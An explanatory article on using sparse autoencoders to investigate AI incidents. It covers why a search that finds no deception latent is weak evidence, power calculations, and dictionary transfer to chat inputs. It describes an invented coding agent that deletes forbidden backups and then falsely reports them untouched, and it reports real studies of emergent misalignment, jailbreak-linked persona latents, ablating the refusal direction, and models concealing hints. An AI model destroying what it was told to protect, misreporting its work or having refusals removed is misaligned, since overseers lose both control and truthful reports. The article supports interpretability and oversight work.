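# Null results from sparse dictionaries in AI incident investigations

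## What is a sparse dictionary, and what counts as finding nothing?

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, learned from data, that lets researchers break a neural network's internal state into parts a person can read. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. SAEs began as a tool in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes, and investigators now also use them to study particular failures. When a deployed model lies to a user or ruins a task, an investigator can rerun the episode, list the dictionary entries that were active and look for one that explains the behaviour. Some of these searches succeed. For example, OpenAI's post on emergent misalignment (the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated tasks) described an entry for a "misaligned persona"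 in GPT-4o.

When a search finds nothing, the investigator has to decide whether the suspected mechanism was absent or the search missed it.

In an invented incident, with invented numbers throughout, a company asks a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on its own) to free disk space and forbids it to touch the backups. The agent deletes the backups, then tells the user they are untouched. One explanation is deception, meaning the model represented its message as false and wrote it anyway. Another is a mistake, such as a mangled path that made the agent delete the wrong folder. The company would respond very differently to each. Its investigators run the transcript through an SAE, and no active entry has a label related to deception, lying or concealment.

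Developers already rely on evidence of this type. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. Readers who accept such a finding as evidence of awareness may be tempted to treat its absence as evidence of an innocent mistake.

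### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. One position in this list, called a neuron, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

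The leading explanation for this muddle is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature here is a concept or property that the model itself represents, and each feature is assumed to correspond to a direction in that space. Only *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with *n* (Levine, *Math for AI safety*, 2026). In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that the networks used such arrangements when features were sparse, meaning that each was present on few inputs. They also warned that it was unclear how much of this carried over to real networks.

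Packing more features than dimensions into a space causes interference. Levine draws five features in a plane as the spokes of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading the first one back gives 1.31, because the second adds 0.31 to the reading. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one to a given tolerance.

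### Encoder, activation rule, decoder

Researchers train an SAE to undo this packing. It has two halves:

$$f = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c$$

Here *x* is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix *W*, adds a bias *b* and applies an activation rule σ, which sets most of the results to zero. The output *f* is a much longer list than *x*. Each entry of *f* is a latent, which is active on a given token if its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of *D*. Each column is the direction belonging to one latent, and the latent's value is the weight on that direction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

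Many papers also call latents "features", but discussing null results requires separate terms because a latent is part of the dictionary and a feature is part of the model. An investigator who searches the dictionary observes latents but wants to draw a conclusion about features.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

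The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither term represents human concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering the features themselves.

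Three activation rules are common. The original recipe uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent values. Because this penalty grows with the size of the active latents as well as their number, it pushes each one below its proper value. TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the *k* largest values on each token and needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold θ, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, pair it with a penalty on L0, the number of latents active on a token. They argue for a threshold because features leak into one another, so an encoder's reading is high when a feature is present but often slightly positive when it is absent. Plain ReLU lets those false positives through,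 and lowering the bias to remove them makes every true reading too small, whereas a threshold removes them without changing the large readings. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, so an outside investigator may well be working with this rule.

### A dictionary small enough to check by hand

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents. Latent A has direction (1, 0) and responds to statements about files. Latent B has direction (0, 1) and responds to concealment. Latent C has direction (−0.8, −0.6) and responds to code. The encoder uses the same directions with no bias, so each reading is the dot product of the activation with the latent's direction. The activation function is JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. Token 1 is the agent's word "untouched", and the other three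 tokens come from elsewhere.

| Token | Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 0.3) | A = 2.0 | (2.0, 0) | 0.09 | 1 |
| 2 | (1.0, 1.5) | A = 1.0, B = 1.5 | (1.0, 1.5) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (−1.6, −1.2) | C = 2.0 | (−1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1.4, −0.6) | C = 1.48 | (−1.18, −0.89) | 0.13 | 1 |

The average L0 is 1.25. To judge the reconstruction, researchers compare the squared error with the spread of the activations around their mean. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained:

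$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The four activations average to (0, 0), so the denominator is the sum of their squared lengths, 13.66. The errors add up to 0.22, so FVU is 0.22/13.66, or 0.016. Explained variance, which is one minus FVU, is 98.4%.

The dictionary is excellent by that standard, but it misses the concealment signal the investigator was looking for. On token 1 the activation has a component of 0.3 along the concealment direction. This is below the threshold, so B does not activate and the 0.3 ends up in the reconstruction error. Training with an L0 penalty encourages this outcome. Each active latent adds λ to the loss, and since A and B point at right angles, switching B on lowers the loss only if the square of its value exceeds λ. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.25, and B would remove only 0.09 of error.

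On the same token, TopK with *k* = 1 also sets B to zero, but because A is larger. ReLU with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 gives its lowest loss at A = 1.8 and B = 0.1, so the concealment latent appears faintly on the list, with both values 0.2 too low. A faint reading is weak evidence, however, because in Levine's pentagon a wholly absent feature reads 0.31 whenever its neighbour is present at strength 1. A threshold discards this kind of leakage along with real traces.

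An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that FVU can also exceed 1, when the reconstruction is worse than that constant guess. If one direction dominates the activations, a low total FVU can make the dictionary look better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B where a single direction carried about 78% of the variance. Total FVU was 0.047, but FVU for everything outside that direction was 0.208. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents an earlier set of SAEs from Google, notes that FVU ignores how the error affects the model's output. Its main measure is instead how much next-token prediction worsens when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.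 When Gao and colleagues ran that test with their 16-million-latent SAE in GPT-4, prediction fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

These figures are all averages over a large body of text. It is a separate question whether the error on a single incident input, meaning the transcript or prompt on which the model misbehaved, can serve as a warning.

### From latents to an explanation

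Training does not label a sparse autoencoder's latents. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active and look for what they share. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They showed examples drawn from the top 20 passages for each latent they discussed and had a language model write descriptions in bulk. They then checked specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active, and found that it was for a few hand-picked latents, at least at high values. They had more difficulty measuring whether a latent is active every time its concept appears. An investigator needs specificity to trust a positive finding, but a null result depends on this second property.

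Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on an automated test because it covered every case in which the latent was active, even though it also covered many in which the latent was inactive.

Once the latents have labels, the investigator of the deleted backups would list the active ones. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues averaged under 300 active latents per token, so a 10,000-token transcript could produce up to three million entries. Sorting them by strength is a poor way to find the latents that most affect the output. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by strength. Attribution,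 a quick estimate of each latent's effect that multiplies its value by the gradient of the output, identified eight of the ten.

Investigators then compare the incident with a matched benign input to remove what it shares with ordinary work. Templeton and colleagues kept latents that were active on all prompts about a concept and inactive on "negative" prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a closer match. They took 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts from a model that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned into bad behaviour, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution within each pair. For the backups, the equivalent is to rerun the same task on the same folders until some runs leave the backups alone and report truthfully.

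Last, the investigator intervenes. Ablation removes a latent from the activation; steering or clamping forces it to a chosen value; in both cases the question is whether behaviour changes. The edit has to leave the reconstruction error in place:

$$x' = x + D(f' - f)$$

where *f′* is the edited list of latent values. If the investigator fed the model the bare reconstruction instead, the error would vanish along with the latent, and any change in behaviour could come from either. Templeton and colleagues offer an example of the whole procedure working. They told Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

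### Four ways to find nothing

Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that an unsuccessful search "leaves several explanations open": the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data, or the encoder. In an investigation, these causes lead to one of four outcomes. Any of the four can occur whether or not the model had a deceptive mechanism. The strength of the null result as evidence depends on the search's detection power, which is the probability that it would have found the mechanism if there had been one.

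The dictionary may contain no relevant latent. The latents active on the agent's final message concern file paths, shell commands and summaries, and a search through all the labels turns up nothing about false reports. Templeton and colleagues thought this was common. They believed they were far from finding all the features in the single layer they studied, and suspected they were orders of magnitude short. A dictionary's size also overstates its coverage, since about 65% of the latents in their largest one were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

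A relevant latent may also exist but be inactive. For example, the dictionary may have a concealment latent that activates on stories about people hiding things but has a value of zero on the agent's message. Token 1 of the worked example shows one way this can happen. Another is feature absorption, where a more specific latent activates instead. Ablating the inactive latent doesn't help the investigator, because the edit formula subtracts nothing and leaves the 0.3 of concealment in the activation.

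A relevant latent can also be active, and on the investigator's list, under a label that hides its relevance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found such a latent by ranking latents by estimated effect and then testing them by steering. It ranked first and was also the strongest of all those they tested at steering a model toward misaligned answers, with a 53% increase. Yet GPT-5, shown the passages that activated it most, described them as long-form political argument. An investigator who scanned the labels for "deception" would have missed it. In the backups case, a latent labelled "corporate press releases" might be worth testing in the same way.

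The remaining outcome looks the most like a real answer. A correctly labeled concealment latent is active on the final message, and the investigator ablates it and reruns the agent, but the agent still deletes the backups and still denies it. The latent may have tracked only the topic of concealment, which an instruction about protected files could raise without any intent to conceal. In that case, the ablation correctly shows that the latent didn't cause the behavior. The model may instead carry the same information along a second route that the ablation did not touch. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that redundant pathways can make a feature the model uses look dispensable. Or the decisive computation may have happened in a different layer, as Templeton and colleagues suspected when some of their prompts showed no interesting intermediate steps.

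## When is a failure to find something evidence that it is absent?

The same problem arises in medical trials. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against misreading trials that find no statistically significant difference between treatments. Alderson (2004), in an editorial with the same title, recalled their objection to calling such trials "negative", because a trial may have had too few patients to rule out an important difference.

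The title is too strong if taken literally. If an investigator lists the contents of a folder and the listing doesn't show a file, that is excellent evidence that the file is absent. The listing is better evidence of absence than the small trial because it was more likely to find whatever was there.

### How far a null result should move belief

Let *M* be the hypothesis that the suspected mechanism operated during the incident. Bayes' rule gives the odds on *M* after a null result:

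$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{null})}{P(\neg M \mid \text{null})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)} \times \frac{P(\text{null} \mid M)}{P(\text{null} \mid \neg M)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, (1 − π)/(1 − α). The numerator is the chance of a null when the mechanism was present, where π is the detection power. The denominator is the chance of a null when the mechanism was absent. The false-alarm rate α is the chance that the investigator "finds" the mechanism when it was absent.

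The ratio is below 1 whenever π exceeds α, so even a poor search provides some evidence of absence. When π equals α, a null result provides no evidence either way. With π at 0.95 and α at 0.05, the ratio is 1/19, and an investigator who began with a 50% probability that the thing sought was present should end at 5%. One who began at 80%, perhaps because the same agent had lied on earlier tasks, should still be at 17%.

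Some researchers use statistical power as a cut-off. *VERITAS* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing hypotheses on medical images, labels a hypothesis "refuted" only if the study had a power of at least 0.80 to detect the smallest effect of interest. Below that, the label is "underpowered". The paper describes a null at power 0.38, from 13 patients, as "essentially no evidence against the hypothesis". This slightly understates the evidence, since by the ratio above such a null would lower an even chance that the effect exists to 39%. The "refuted" label is riskier, because a null at a power of exactly 0.80 lowers an even chance only to 17%.

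### Four steps between a mechanism and a finding

A medical researcher can calculate a study's power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists, from the number of patients. An investigator searching with a sparse dictionary has no such formula, but can break power down into the probability that each step of the search succeeds.

| Step | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The concept is readable from the activations at this layer | 0.9 |
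| 2 | The dictionary contains a latent for it | 0.6 |
| 3 | That latent is active on the incident input | 0.65 |
| 4 | The investigator recognises the latent as relevant | 0.8 |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Their product is 0.28, so the search would miss a real mechanism 72% of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the likelihood ratio for a null result is 0.72/0.95, or 0.76. In the case of the deleted backups, an investigator who thought deception was 50% likely before running the SAE should still think it about 43% likely afterwards.

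Improving the easy steps doesn't help much. Even if steps 1, 3 and 4 were perfect, the missing latents would limit power to 0.6, and the 50% would fall only to 30%. To reach a power of 0.95, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

Step 2 probably doesn't come close, given how incomplete Templeton and colleagues believed their dictionaries were. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list "feature completeness", the assumption that the SAE captures all causally relevant features, among four assumptions that causal claims from SAEs need. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section setting out such assumptions, though they chose the papers by hand and don't offer them as a sample of the field. They also cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the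 same data, so an investigator with the smaller dictionary could not have found them.

Power also varies with where the investigator looks. Investigators can estimate it with positive controls, which are inputs or directions where they know the mechanism operates. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a check on one interpretability test in two small Pythia language models. The test detected the control 79% of the time at layer 4 of the smaller model and every time at layer 8. In the larger model, the rates were 55% and 7%, but these don't measure power because the control itself often failed there. At the layer with the 7% rate, removing the control direction should have damaged prediction of the concept more than prediction elsewhere, but it damaged it less in 93% of cases.

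### When the steps fail together

Multiplying the four numbers gives an exact result if each is conditional on the steps before it. An investigator is more likely to have averages, such as the share of all concepts that have a latent and how often a typical latent is active when it should be. Multiplying averages gives the wrong result when one cause affects several steps.

Rarity could be such a cause. Suppose half of all concepts are common in the dictionary's training text. These always have a latent, which is active on 90% of the inputs where it should be. The other half are rare. Only 20% of these have a latent, and it is active on 40% of the inputs where it should be. The averages are 0.6 and 0.65, as in the table. But with the other two steps unchanged, power is 0.65 for a common concept and 0.06 for a rare one. A null result lowers a 50% suspicion to 27% for the common concept and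 barely changes it for the rare one. If concealment in an agent's status reports is rare in the training text, the overall power of 0.28 is far too high for that investigation.

Incidents also tend to involve unusual inputs, so a rate measured on ordinary text may make step 3 look more reliable than it is in an incident. The unfamiliar context may also make the latent harder to recognise.

### What a probe can certify

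*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that more mature tools can't fully solve the problem of low power, because part of it remains for any tool that discards information. The paper groups together inputs that give a particular observer the same reading. Anything the observer computes from that reading, such as a verdict, must be the same for every input in the group.

Now let the observer be an interpretability probe *p* that reads a model's internal representation φ(*s*) of an input *s*. If the probe gives different readings for two inputs, the representations must differ, because a function can't return two outputs for one input:

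$$p(\varphi(s_1)) \neq p(\varphi(s_2)) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(s_1) \neq \varphi(s_2)$$

If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's internal state differs between them, though the model may not use that difference. Equal readings show that the internal state is the same only if the probe never gives the same reading for two different representations. Mahran calls different representations with the same reading "merged". If a probe can merge representations, equal readings don't establish whether the model separates the inputs.

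The two-dimensional dictionary from the previous section gives the same output for many different activations. On the agent's word "untouched", the activation was (2.0, 0.3), and the only active latent was A, at 2.0. If the same word produced (2.0, 0) in an honest run, the dictionary would again give only A = 2.0, as it does for every activation (2.0, *y*) with *y* between −3.5 and 0.5. An investigator comparing the two runs would see identical latents even though the concealment component differs, and repeating the comparison would not change this.

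Mahran applies the result directly to sparse dictionaries. A dictionary can only set a lower bound on the features a model has, so failing to find a feature does not show that the model lacks it. A null result proves absence only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and even then it proves only that the feature is absent from that representation.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* is a single-author preprint from October 2026, but this part of the proof takes one line and is easy to check. It is less clear how much the proof covers. Its groups are exact, so two inputs are either identical to an observer or different, whereas the features of real networks overlap by degrees. Mahran leaves the graded case open. Raw activations for two different prompts will almost never match exactly, so under the exact definition a language model distinguishes nearly all inputs.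 An investigator wants to know whether a difference is large enough, and of the right kind, to have caused the behaviour.

An investigator can meet the condition that a probe loses no information by keeping both the latents and the reconstruction error, because the reconstruction and the error add up to the original activation. An investigator who sets the error aside because nobody can label it loses information.

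A null result that cannot certify a mechanism's absence can still support it. Mahran's result is compatible with a search of power 0.95 lowering the probability that a suspected mechanism is present from 50% to 5%, and most incident decisions need good odds rather than proof. But the result also gives a reason why repeating the search may not reduce the remaining doubt. If the mechanism lies in a distinction that the tool merges, the tool has zero power to detect it, however often the investigator runs it.

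### Null results from several tools

The natural reply is to combine different tools, as Nanda (2025) proposes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, expects no current method to be highly reliable and acknowledges that interpretability struggles to prove the absence of deception, but argues that internal analysis combined with external tests is more robust than either alone. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that safety needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

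If the tools err independently, null results from several weak searches can together be strong evidence of absence. Each null result multiplies the odds that the mechanism is present by the same ratio. With a power of 0.28 and a 5% false-alarm rate, three null results lower a suspicion of 50% to 30%, and eleven lower it to below 5%. But running more searches also makes a false alarm more likely. If the mechanism is absent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of eleven searches will detect it anyway.

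The tools may also share a weakness. Suppose the mechanism, if present, had a 30% chance of being hidden from every tool at once, while each tool's overall power stayed at 0.28.

| Null results | Belief in the mechanism, independent errors | Belief in the mechanism, 30% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 30% | 33% |
| 11 | 4% | 23% |
| No limit | 0% | 23% |

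The first few null results look much the same in both columns, so an investigator can't tell from them which column applies. In the second column, further searches will never bring the suspicion below 23%.

A shared failure of this kind probably prolonged the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Its two flight recorders each carried an acoustic beacon. Ships listened for 31 days along the expected flight path and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they later used this and three other failed searches to map where the wreck probably lay. They capped the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 0.9, because manufacturers and operators tend to overrate their equipment, and put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8.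 If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were mounted so close together that they shared the same fate, the chance was 0.72. The team settled on 0.77.

A later search found the wreck in April 2011, after one week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon gave no signal even with a charged battery, and the team concluded that both beacons had probably failed. The team had already doubted the beacons and drawn a second map that assumed they were dead, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the covered area. One miss doesn't show that 0.77 was a bad estimate, since a miss should happen about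 a quarter of the time at that figure. But Stone and colleagues wrote that they should have treated beacon failure and the wreck's position as joint unknowns, as in the calculation in the right-hand column above.

They were more cautious about the surface search, in which nobody spotted any debris for almost six days. This was so improbable under their model that they gave a 0.7 probability to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. An investigator can make the same allowance when searching with a dictionary. With a 0.7 probability that the search was ineffective, a null result can never multiply the odds that the target is present by less than about 0.7, however good the search looks on paper.

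In an incident investigation, it is often easy to identify the failures that different methods share. If a concept isn't readable at a layer, two SAEs of different sizes on that layer will both miss it, and so will a linear probe, which is a classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe does avoid steps 2 and 4, because it needs neither a latent nor a label for a latent. If the same language model described the latents in two dictionaries, both dictionaries can have the same misleading label. Reading the agent's written reasoning and asking it what happened both depend on text that the agent produced.

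Mahran's exact criterion for cases without noise is that a new observer adds discrimination only if it separates some pair of inputs that the existing observers together don't. The paper's example is a judge who marks worked solutions by looking only at the final digit. This judge can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, and adding more judges with the same rubric doesn't help. A second judge who checks only whether the reasoning is valid can separate the two solutions, even without knowing the answers.

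Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this question, the thesis that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than repeated evidence of one kind. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, modelled evidence from instruments that might be unreliable and found exceptions to the thesis. If an unreliable instrument answers at random, repeated agreement from one instrument is a sign that it is reliable, which can outweigh the benefit of variety. Claveau (2013) found that the thesis holds if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead, although greater independence still didn't always mean stronger confirmation. Landes, in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, attributes these exceptions to the way Claveau measured independence. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties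 of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allowed for both random error and bias and found that the thesis holds in most realistic cases.

A sparse dictionary resembles a biased instrument because it returns the same latents for the same activation every time, so trying a different tool is more useful than rerunning the same one. But agreement between null results is weaker evidence than agreement between positive ones, because a tool that can't detect anything will also return a null result.

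Eftekharizadeh (2026) takes a stricter view than Nanda in *What Would Falsify It?*, which tests whether language models reuse the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. A planted hint naming a wrong option made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet their explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Three kinds of internal test, each with its own control, failed to establish that the computation behind the explanation was sensitive to the hint. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such sensitivity is "not established", because a different subspace, a nonlinear encoding or an untested component could have carried the hint's influence. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits were unequal in size, which makes the pass hard to interpret.

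That caution is right for tests of unknown power on a weak signal, but applying it everywhere discards information. If three tools each had a power of 0.9 and failed for unrelated reasons, null results from all of them would be strong evidence of absence. The rule works best as a default for investigators who don't know the power of their tests.

Investigators can also look for direct evidence of the rival explanation. In the backups case, the shell log may show that the agent's delete command contained a mangled path. If such a path appears in 60% of honest mistakes of this kind and 5% of deceptive deletions, finding one would lower the probability of deception from 50% to about 8%. Three independent null results from the SAE would lower it less.

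## What happens when a dictionary trained on web text is used on chat, agent or jailbreak inputs?

The company in the backups case would probably reuse an existing SAE rather than train a new one. Researchers usually train SAEs on the kind of text used to pre-train language models, such as web pages, books and code. They often take the activations from a base model, which has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned into a chat assistant. Most of the dictionaries in Google's first Gemma Scope release, for example, are for base models.

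An agent's transcript looks quite different from a web page, so it is out-of-distribution for a dictionary trained on web text, even if the deployed model was trained on many similar transcripts. This mismatch could weaken the last three of the four steps between a mechanism and a finding. Recognition is one of them, since a label based on web pages may not describe a latent's role in a conversation.

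### Two dictionaries for one chat model

In 2024, a team of interpretability researchers tested how much the training text matters by training two SAEs that differed only in that text. They trained both on activations from just before layer 13 of 24 in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, used ReLU and saw 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations with chatbots. The team wrapped each Pile document in Qwen's chat format, as if a user had pasted it into a message, so both sets contained the markers that open and close a turn.

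Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Average L0 | Explained variance | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

The last column is the rise in next-token prediction loss, Gemma Scope's preferred measure. On chat, the web-text SAE used about 30% more latents per token than the chat SAE and still left about 30% more of the variance unexplained. Those gaps are noticeable but not alarming, and an investigator who looked only at explained variance might well accept a dictionary that scores 75% on chat and 81% on web text.

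### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The team then tested whether each dictionary could represent one particular thing that the model uses. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and a single direction in their activations controls much of this behaviour. To find it, researchers record the activation at the last token before the model's answer, for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

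$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, in which erasing the refusal direction prevents refusal and adding it makes a model refuse even benign requests. The direction is therefore a good positive control, and researchers can compute it without a dictionary.

The Qwen team computed *r* from 64 pairs of requests, and then computed it again from each SAE's reconstructions. Since a reconstruction is *Df* + *c*, the constant *c* cancels in the subtraction:

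$$\hat{r} = D\,(\bar{f}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{\text{harmless}}) = \sum_i \mu_i d_i$$

μ*ᵢ* is the difference in latent *i*'s average value between harmful and harmless requests, and *dᵢ* is the latent's direction. If a dictionary had a clean latent for refusal, one μ would be large and most of the others close to zero.

To measure how well each SAE could reconstruct *r*, the team kept the *k* latents with the largest absolute differences, refitted their weights to best match *r*, and recorded the remaining error. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reach a lower error than the chat SAE reached with one.

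The web-text SAE's individual latents were also harder to interpret. In the chat SAE, the two latents with the largest positive differences were active on the markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text SAE, the corresponding two were active on markers, often those ending the assistant's own answer, and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Someone investigating why Qwen refused a request could look at the web-text pair and report that nothing related to refusal was active.

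For a causal test, the team took from each SAE the latent whose direction lay closest to *r* and removed that direction from the activations:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

with *d* scaled to length 1. Unlike ordinary latent ablation, this edit has an effect even where the latent is inactive. The team applied it at every layer and every token while Qwen answered 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing *r* itself. The web-text latent turned out to track mentions of harm, on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", instead of the end of a harmful request. The team's guess was that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to earn one of 32,768 latents, while text about harm is common.

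The steering test counted refusals but did not score whether the resulting answers were dangerous or even sensible, and a model this small often gives poor answers once it stops refusing. The team also trained only one SAE on each kind of text, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between training runs.

To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model, the team trained two more SAEs on activations from the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on the chat data and one on the Pile. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text, and it had a single latent closer to that direction. For this task, the training data mattered more than the model version.

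### Evidence that dictionaries transfer

Galichin and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing old dictionaries. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on two billion tokens of web text, at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching the input from web text to chat increased the fraction of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added 2 to 3%. SAEs trained on chat models and chat data did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

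The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether these percentages are relative or percentage points. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on web text, a relative rise of 7% brings the unexplained share to 21.4%, while a rise of seven points brings it to 27%. Either way, the input mattered more than the version of the model, as it had for Qwen 1.5. The paper's Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, its base and chat versions may be unusually alike, and swapping them would worsen reconstruction less than it does in other model families.

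They attribute the transfer to "feature drift", in which fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones. To test this, they ran the same text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of the total depending on depth. On these tokens, the squared error of the SAE's reconstruction was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the dictionary captured part of what fine-tuning had changed. The two versions shared only 10 to 50% of their active latents. Because the test used web text, it bears on a change of model and gives little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

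Their refusal experiment is closer to an investigation. In Gemma-2-2B, they picked the base-model latents whose values rose most on harmful requests to the chat model, and used them to rebuild the refusal direction. One latent gave a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the true direction, and 64 latents gave 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. But when they removed this approximation from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, matching the effect of removing the true direction.

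OpenAI's "misaligned persona" latent in GPT-4o also came from a dictionary trained on pre-training text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens. They then applied it to conversations with the chat version and with copies they had fine-tuned on wrong answers in one narrow field, such as car maintenance. Those copies gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

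To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared each latent's average value before and after fine-tuning on a set of 44 test prompts. They steered with the 1,000 latents that had risen most and kept the ten with the strongest effects on misalignment. They called the strongest one "toxic persona". In web text it was mostly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Although the dictionary had been trained without chat logs, adding this latent's direction to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The latent was also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), particularly those that tell the model to play a character.

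### Why both results can hold

A dictionary can score well on explained variance and still lose one small direction, as with concealment in the two-dimensional example. In the Qwen experiment, the web-text SAE reconstructed chat activations tolerably well overall but did badly on the one direction the team cared about.

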